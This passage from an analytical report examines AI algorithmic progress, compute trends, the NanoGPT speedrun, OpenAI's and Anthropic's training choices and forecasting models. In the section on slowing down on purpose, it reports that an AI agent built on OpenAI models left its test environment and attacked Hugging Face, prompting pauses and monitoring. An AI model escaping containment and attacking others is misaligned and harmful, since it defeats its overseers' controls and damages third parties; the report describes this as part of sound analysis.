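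The simple method gives much higher figures for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the median fall is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is about 60-fold. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model in 2025 that used about a tenth of the training compute of one it had released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. But the rates at individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary figure is precise.

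| Method | Measure of performance | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | Benchmarks | 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, most efficient models | Benchmarks | 9-fold |
| Cheapest model at each score | Benchmarks | 16-fold to 60-fold |

Part of the difference arises because predicting text mainly reflects pretraining, whereas benchmark scores also rise with better post-training. Scores can also rise because developers aimed at those particular benchmarks or because test questions leaked into the training data. Reasoning models can reach a high score with less training compute but use more computation for every answer, so some of the apparent saving is computation moved from training to answering.

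### Paying to be first

Another part of the difference comes from who reached each score first. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that the high figures came from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field think Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, anyone who matched their scores with ordinary methods would seem to have made a great advance.

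Removing the two models lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the two models weren't the main cause, but still thought such widely varying results made the method unreliable. Even so, he expected the compute needed to match one of the most efficient models of September 2025 to fall about 13-fold in the following year.

The effect he described does occur in individual cases. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and probably used far less compute, though nobody had invented a much better method in that week.

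Suppose a milestone would cost $50 million with the best methods available today. A developer in a hurry spends $200 million because it doesn't take the time to perfect those methods. Over the next year the best methods become three times as efficient, and a patient follower reaches the same milestone for about $17 million. The recorded cost has fallen 12-fold, but only a factor of three comes from better methods, and the other factor of four comes from the extra money the first developer spent to be early.

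This is the difference between the earliest route and the cheapest one. A leader in a race has reason to choose the earliest, while followers, who can no longer be first, have more reason to save money. Followers also know that the milestone is possible, and they can train their models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). Because the follower's total doesn't include the cost of training the leader's model, *A Rosetta Stone* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate. The simple method includes them, so it can be used to work out what a follower has to pay but not what the leader could have saved.

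A forecaster should therefore not use the followers' rate to predict when someone will reach a new milestone. In the earlier example, closing a trillionfold gap took just under 12 years with training compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year. Using 60-fold for algorithmic progress would shorten this to about 5 years, but followers achieved that rate partly by copying a leader.

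### Where the gains came from

The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small networks with and without the period's main improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved.

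Most of the improvements individually saved less than half of the training compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7, but some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the experiments didn't cover brings the total to about 76. That leaves an almost 300-fold gap.

Their explanation is that two of the changes save more compute as training runs get larger. One was replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, introduced in 2017. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between making models bigger and training them on more data. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. If this pattern extends to about 10^22 operations, which was on trend for notable models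 in 2023, the total efficiency gain is about 3,360-fold, including the smaller improvements. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

So the measured rate of progress depends on how fast budgets grow. Compute in notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. This corresponds roughly to

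advantage over LSTMs = constant × C^0.35

where C is the compute in the training run. If C grew only 2-fold a year, the advantage would grow by about 27%. If budgets stopped growing, it wouldn't grow at all. In none of these cases has anyone invented anything after the transformer.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. This makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. A series of such models will therefore show rapid progress every year when compared with LSTMs, but only a single doubling in efficiency when compared with ordinary transformers.

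This complicates the usual formula for effective compute, which treats training compute and algorithmic progress as independent. Suppose a forecaster has measured algorithmic progress of 1.63-fold a year while compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and now expects compute growth to slow to 2-fold. If progress continues at the old rate, effective compute will grow 3.3-fold a year. Allowing for the effect of scale on progress lowers this to 2.5-fold. The two methods would have given indistinguishable forecasts while compute grew steadily, for the same reason that Moore's law and Wright's law look alike while production grows steadily.

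This also means that the apparently steady improvement over eleven years may have come mostly from one change of approach, whose benefits kept growing because developers kept spending more. That fits the cost-minimising model better than it fits a model in which small inventions arrive regularly.

However, the largest transformers in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the results have to be extrapolated a long way to reach training runs of about 10^22 operations. Researchers have also put much less effort into learning to train large LSTMs than large transformers, so LSTMs may look worse than they are. And 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, or many small inventions that the experiments left out, might explain the difference.

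A less demanding milestone gives a similar result. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose post Willison (2026) quotes, trained a model for about $73 that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, but it includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests the fall might consist of 6-fold from hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from making fuller use of the chips. These are guesses, but they would leave about 1.9-fold a year for everything except hardware. Byrnes adds that the gains from fuller use of chips are limited, since use can't exceed 100%.

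### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of Karpathy's savings came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 using eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of text, but they can change almost anything else. Everyone uses the same chips, so training time is a good measure of the cost of computation. Each record comes with its code, which makes this one of the most complete histories of a fixed milestone in AI.

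| Record | Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new way of adjusting the network during training |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention, a newly released software tool |
| 20 | January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several small changes |
| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | |

By June 2026 the record was 77 seconds, as Wang (2026) reported, and an AI system had set it.

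METR (2026) used an AI model to help sort the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon has since spread to much larger models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. FlexAttention cut training time by 30%, though the contestant mostly switched to a tool that others had built.

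Extrapolating from the early records would have overestimated later progress. From record 1 to record 20, training time halved about every two months. At that rate, it would have fallen to between one and two seconds by March 2026, but the actual time was 86 seconds.

Counting records instead of months works much better. Over the first 20 records, each doubling in the number of records cut the time by about 47%. Extending this trend to record 77 gives 53 seconds, which is too optimistic by a factor of 1.6, compared with 60 when counting months. This is Wright's law with records in place of units produced. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) found that records in video-game speedruns improve in a similar way, and that extending the pattern predicts better than assuming the record will stand. But a forecaster in January 2025 would also have had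 to guess that there would be 57 more records in the next 14 months.

The early rate didn't last, because contestants ran out of ideas to borrow. In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement took about $200 of contestants' labour before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. New ideas needed roughly eight times as much work per 1% as borrowed ones. Early contestants were followers, using techniques such as rotary embeddings and FlexAttention that other researchers had already paid to develop. A budget for the later gains based on the early price would have been about $17,000, but the work cost about $200,000.

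After record 19, each 1% of progress took a fairly steady 16 or so hours of work, but progress over time was much less steady. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. A trend fitted to the first half of 2025 would have shown almost no progress. This favours a model that includes how much work people do, although the estimates of effort are rough. METR interviewed two contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, but the AI's estimates matched the contestants' own figures only weakly.

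Even the average rate depends on the start date. The speedrun cut training time 31-fold in under two years, or about 6.5-fold a year. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Much of the knowledge already existed in 2024, but people had put little effort into applying it to a model this small.

His figure is close to the 1.58-fold a year that his earlier experiments imply for training runs of about this size, and well below the 2.8-fold of Ho and colleagues, as we would expect if the largest gains appear only in large training runs. But the close match with his experiments is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the period that both calculations cover, the speedrun rate implies a total gain of 6.8-fold, while the experiments imply only 2.9-fold.

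By 2026, contestants had tuned the existing method so closely that most changes made it worse. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three students tried about two dozen ideas to save 0.6 seconds. In one test, they let the training process adjust a setting that earlier contestants had fixed, and the setting returned to almost the same value. The change that worked took about 15 lines of code and added a small correction without replacing anything. A replacement had to beat a component that others had spent months refining, so a method with more potential could easily lose at first.

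The contest's small scale creates a similar problem. A method like the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute, might save little in an 80-second run and a lot in one that lasts months. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods might even do worse in small tests and better in large ones. A developer who can afford only small experiments could then reject the method that would be cheapest at full scale.

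## When AI developers changed route

Experiments can cost a developer far more than the training run they lead to. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI had changed how it used its chips.

### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

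Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the fullest account of the shift towards post-training. Developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found the methods behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training much more productive. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

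Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200m | $2m | $202m |
| Reasoning methods, same performance | $20m | $2m | $22m |

These figures are outside estimates, not numbers from OpenAI's accounts. Epoch AI's actual guess for GPT-4.5 is a little under $500 million, and the tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

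Post-training was such a bargain because so little was being spent on it. Tripling a $200 million pretraining run costs another $400 million, while tripling $2 million of post-training costs another $4 million and helps at least as much. If we take the rule literally and treat the two triplings as equally useful, performance depends on P × R, where P and R are spending on pretraining and post-training in millions of dollars. In the second row of the table, P × R is 40. The cheapest way to get 40 is to spend √40, or about $6.3 million, on each, for a total of $12.6 million. A developer who cared only about the cost of the final run would have kept moving money into post-training until spending on the two was equal.

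OpenAI couldn't quickly scale up post-training on a large model. That needs good data, which takes time to design and collect, and a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive the larger the model is. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had. This was the fastest way to get a better model, but it may not have produced the best one. Transformer points out that OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger model.

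Saving money on the training run was probably a minor consideration. In Epoch AI's illustration, switching methods saves $180 million, or 2% of a $9 billion research budget. Time and chips for experiments were the scarce resources. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. To estimate that R&D compute cost $5 billion in 2024, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. Spreading it over four would raise the 2024 figure to $7 billion and lower the growth in R&D compute in 2025 from 80% to 29%.

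Other developers were making similar choices. According to figures from Kaplan in IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Compute in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which would be a 56-fold increase over the same period. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, stayed closer to that trend but weren't clearly better than rivals that used much less compute. Extending the compute trend would have given a roughly correct forecast for the largest runs but a wrong one for the best models, whose capabilities were improving faster than before.

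### Was it a shortage of chips?

The rival explanation is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips to continue the old trend. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a training run large enough to stay on trend would have used around half of the company's chips for three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went on answering users. That would leave about 280,000 of its 500,000 chips for everything else, so if a run used 200,000, all other research would have at most 80,000. The chips also had to be close together to train one model efficiently, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be the only data centre big enough.

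The old trend was bound to break at some point. If each GPT model uses 100 times the compute of the one before and a new one comes out every two years, the developer needs ten times as many chips each year, or better ones. Even with three years between models, it needs almost five times as many each year. You considered the first pace unrealistic and the second only ambitious.

A chip shortage explains why OpenAI didn't train a model much larger than GPT-4.5. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 was smaller, since OpenAI had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size and had more chips by the summer of 2025. The improvement in post-training, not the shortage, explains how a model with less training compute could be better.

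The two explanations also overlap, because a shortage acts like a high price. OpenAI could have used more chips for pretraining by giving up experiments or paying customers. The shortage was never worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI might have rented more chips by outbidding other users, though perhaps not in one place or soon enough.

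OpenAI may also have tried the old route and been disappointed. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. In Weitzman's terms, OpenAI would have paid to open a box and found a disappointing prize. A commenter on the forum LessWrong goes further in *gw's Shortform* (2026), calling it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, an outsider would be wrong to assume that OpenAI had compared two known costs, because it learned one of them only by trying the old route.

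### Did pretraining come back?

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that once developers spend as much on post-training as on pretraining, tripling post-training is no longer cheap, and the best way to improve a model is to spend more on both. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a rate at which $2 million of spending becomes $2 billion in a year. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to return towards its old trend, though perhaps not for long.

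This forecast from a cost-minimising model is more specific than most. It implies that growth in pretraining pauses while post-training is better value for money, then resumes within a year or so. Someone extending the recent trend in the best models' compute would have expected the slow growth to continue.

We can't check the forecast directly, because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for GPT-6. The best indirect evidence is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. The loss is given as log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. If we assume natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of x means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−x).

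| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Later OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |

As thezvi noted, GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

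The factor of seven depends on treating 2022 to 2025 as a single trend. Most of the fall in loss during those years came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when it dropped by 0.08 in a year or less. So the record looks more like a fast start, a long pause and a second fast period. The pause coincides with the years when OpenAI was getting most of its gains from post-training. If we leave out the pause, progress in 2026 is still fast but may not be unprecedented.

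OpenAI mostly credits long-term investment and, to a lesser extent, AI's automation of research, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. The LessWrong commenter gw proposes a similar explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used chips that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

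If gw is right, extending the new slope would be a mistake. A developer can apply a two-year backlog of improvements only once, and after that loss should fall more slowly unless research itself has sped up. There are only about nine months of data after the break, which is too little to tell.

Epoch AI's reasoning would lead us to expect the renewed progress, but we can't infer a model's training compute from its loss alone. By thezvi's reading, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. If algorithmic progress was threefold a year and GPT-5.5 came about a year later, it could have reached that loss with a third of the compute. So the forecast that pretraining would become worthwhile again looks right, but the forecast about GPT-6's training compute remains unconfirmed.

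### Is the curve real?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small. That is less of a problem than it might seem, because OpenAI scored every model on the same text, so an easy sample would be easy for all of them. It would be worse if the newer models had trained on more code that resembled OpenAI's own, because their loss would then fall without a similar improvement on other text.

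In a partial check, Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's sample. The model scored 0.819, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures thezvi quotes. This makes it less likely that the low scores are specific to OpenAI's models, although Microsoft had access to the evaluation data.

OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are longer, the same code might take 95 tokens instead of 100. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token would then have a total loss of 91 on that code, or 0.96 per new token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would therefore be a real improvement that looked like a standstill. This could explain part of the pause, but not the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

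The scale is also hard to interpret. No model can predict all of the code perfectly, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about a sixth of the reducible loss if the floor were 0, and about half if it were 0.6. OpenAI says smaller falls should bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so a forecaster can't predict future abilities by extending the loss trend.

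### Claude and the 10^26 threshold

Anthropic provided a more direct test of the compute trend in December 2026. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many far fewer. On the old GPT trend, a training run in 2025 would have used about 10^27. A LessWrong user reports in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan's figure includes post-training, so Anthropic hadn't simply moved computation from pretraining to post-training.

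Some of these models were among the best in the world when they came out. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

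This counts against a general return to the compute trend in 2026, but "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of AI models on LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that its next large pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10^27. You had expected no pretraining run of 10^27 until 2027. The trend may therefore be delayed rather than over, at least for the largest models.

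The disclosure also shows a practical weakness of trend extrapolation in AI. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders extend their own estimates. Nesov had guessed that one generation of Claude Opus models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. A forecaster whose compute estimates are several times too high will underestimate algorithmic progress by the same factor, because the models reached the same performance with less compute. Someone modelling Anthropic's choices would have made the same mistake, since that also requires knowing the costs.

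### DeepSeek and the export controls

Governments can also make computation scarce. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had much the same computing speed as its H100 but less than half the bandwidth for moving data between chips. A year later the United States banned sales of the H800 to China too. The controls acted as a price shock to one input. Like the British mills that had to use Indian cotton, Chinese engineers had to use a substitute with a known defect.

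In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Five months earlier, Meta had used about 31 million hours on H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which did worse on most tests. But DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. Meta's model also seems easy to beat on efficiency, given Shah's objection to the followers' rate of progress.

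Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was about as cheap as the trend implied. He estimated that training costs normally fall about fourfold a year. He also thought V3 was worse than the best American models of a year earlier, which would account for at least another twofold saving. On those assumptions, an eightfold saving would be normal. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and if the exact figure was $45 million, V3 was exactly on trend. Amodei was a competitor who wanted stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. Still, his fourfold rate isn't far from the threefold rate that Epoch AI measured.

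Some of DeepSeek's work was a clear response to the H800's slower connections between chips, and is a good small example of induced innovation. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for managing communication, and arranged the training so that data moved between chips during other calculations. A team with full-speed connections would have had less reason to do this.

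Most of the other savings would have appealed to any developer. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained much of it with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Both methods also save money when running on unrestricted chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. That fits the scarcity explanation, but a company in that position would want to save computation anyway, because it could then train a better model with the chips it had.

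DeepSeek also benefited from following American developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. They can train on American models' answers, adopt methods that others have already proved, and pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, seven months of progress equals about a fourfold increase. The estimate is for 2026, not 2024, so this is only a rough guide, but following could have saved DeepSeek as much compute as any response to scarcity.

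To isolate the effect of chip scarcity, we would need to compare DeepSeek with followers that had plenty of chips but were just as skilled and as keen to save money. No such comparison exists for V3. There is good evidence that scarcity affected the direction of some of DeepSeek's engineering, but only weak evidence that it made AI cheaper overall. Scarcity may even have slowed DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had delayed its next model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

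### Slowing down on purpose

In 2026, OpenAI slowed its training for two reasons that appear in neither the cost-minimising model nor trend extrapolation. In July, an AI agent based on two of the company's models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (AFP, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, ARY News, 2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. It gave both reasons on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

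OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The new security standards led to significant costs and research delays, and monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

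An economist could include such pauses in a cost-minimising model by adding the cost of an accident. If a pause costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point, it breaks even. But as with switching costs, nobody outside the company knows these numbers, and a modeller who picks them afterwards can explain any pause, or the lack of one.

OpenAI's rules would have been a better basis for predicting the pause. The company had published the threshold in advance and required stronger safeguards once a model might cross it. Someone who knew this and expected Astra to be good at hacking could have forecast a delay without knowing any costs. OpenAI acted more like Nelson and Winter's firms, which follow routines, than like a laboratory comparing routes.

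Outsiders can't easily tell how much such decisions cost a developer. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by September, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training frees chips for customers, so a shortage of chips would have made pausing cheaper for OpenAI, though that doesn't mean it paused for this reason.

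Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both dates and decides for itself when the work is finished. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. However, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an AP report published by Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

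A company in a race should be reluctant to pause, but pausing may cost the leader little of its lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This reasoning applies to a leader whose closest rivals are followers, and less to OpenAI and Anthropic in their race with each other.

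The cost-minimising model would make a clearer prediction if developers agreed on a limit instead of pausing one at a time. OpenAI has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they could also use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's history makes a shift to reinforcement learning easy to believe, since its models improved a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss barely changed.

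The pauses so far are too short to show up clearly in a capability trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a two-week pause delays everything by two weeks, the horizon on any later date will be about 8% shorter than it would have been. A six-week delay would make it 23% shorter. Both effects are small compared with METR's margin of error for a single model such as Claude Opus 4.6.

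## AI forecasts that model inputs, prices and choices

A two-week pause barely changes the time-horizon curve, but a lasting slowdown in spending on computing could change it a lot. A forecaster who only extends the curve can't estimate how much, because the curve doesn't include spending. Estimating the effect requires replacing the curve with a model of what makes AI improve.

Such a model requires more estimates that could be wrong, including the gain from extra experiments and the rate at which good ideas run out. Nobody has measured either very well.

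Some of these models only track inputs. The forecaster supplies a path for computing budgets, and the equations convert it into a forecast of AI progress. In others, a decision-maker in the model chooses, for example, how much to invest, or whether to spend the next dollar on a human researcher or an AI agent. This report calls only models with such a choice cost-minimising.

### If computing budgets grow more slowly

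*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is a model of inputs. It starts from the equation Y = F(A × C), in which the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the multiplier A from algorithmic progress. A second equation explains where algorithmic progress comes from:

yearly increase in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, the operations a developer uses for experiments rather than the final training run, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises.

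Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this growth rate settles down once the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing g for a continuous growth rate, that happens when β × g(A) = λ × g(E), so

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

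If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, and

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R&D compute)

Both the time horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. With that multiplier, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months if R&D compute grows fourfold a year, and every 13.6 months if it grows twofold.

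To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues studied two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so A is fixed. They measured the Llama models' time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for models that had too little training data for their size raised this to 95%.

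The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the line flattens slightly at the top. The comparison also tests only the first equation, not the more doubtful assumption that experimental compute determines the pace of algorithmic progress.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its computing costs up to 2030, which imply that compute will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than on the trend.

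Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months for two years and every 14 months after that, a milestone three doublings away still arrives on time, but one eight doublings away takes 88 months instead of 56. Each further doubling adds seven months to the delay. The delays are longer still if γ falls as compute grows, and the flattening line may be a sign that it does. Allowing for this raised the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

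The forecast still relies on extrapolation, but it assumes that the ratio between the time horizon's growth and compute's growth will stay the same, rather than that the time horizon will keep growing at its past rate. Its most important parameter is the future growth of R&D compute, which the forecaster takes from a company's plans.

The ratio has not held up well since. Until 2028 the model gives much the same forecast as the old trend, a doubling about every seven months, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, and by the ratio, R&D compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to produce it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose by about 80% in 2025. After allowing for better chips, that is perhaps a 2.4-fold rise in operations. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's spending in 2025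 against the best models of a later period, but the gap between 14-fold and 2.4-fold is very large.

Most Claude models of 2026 came from small training runs. That alone doesn't refute the forecasting model, which is driven by R&D compute, because a developer could have put its extra chips into experiments. But it doesn't count in the model's favour either. If final runs stop growing and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, the same equations give a doubling time of about 14 months.

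The model leaves out two possible explanations for the faster pace. Reasoning models may have changed F, the link between effective compute and the time horizon. AI may also be doing some of the research, but the model treats experimental compute as the only input to new ideas, so AI can't keep accelerating its own progress without more chips. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference. With plausible numbers, halving compute growth then cuts the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

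The claim that slower compute growth would slow AI down is still untested, because the slowdown hasn't happened.

### A planner who decides how much to invest

OpenAI would presumably change its spending plan if it learned that extra compute was producing less progress. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes this kind of response. In the model, a planner for the whole economy decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips and data centres, in hardware and software research, and in everything else. The planner's goal is to maximise the present value of all future consumption.

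In the model, investment produces effective compute, which determines what share of work AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do it. Automation then raises output, which gives the planner more to invest.

For example, suppose $100 billion of data centres would add $8 billion a year to consumption indefinitely. If the planner discounts the future at 5% a year, that stream is worth $160 billion, so the planner builds them. At 10%, it is worth only $80 billion, so the planner doesn't. The growth of compute therefore depends on expected returns and the planner's patience, which someone extending the compute trend can ignore. Rapid expansion also costs extra in the model, so the planner has a reason to spread construction out.

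An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute is needed for automation. The planner then tends to invest less at first and revises the plan as results come in.

Epoch AI used a hypothetical planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. This leaves out racing, which brought an invention forward by 14 years in Barzel's example. Another setting lets the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research, but that reduces investment, whereas a race can increase it.

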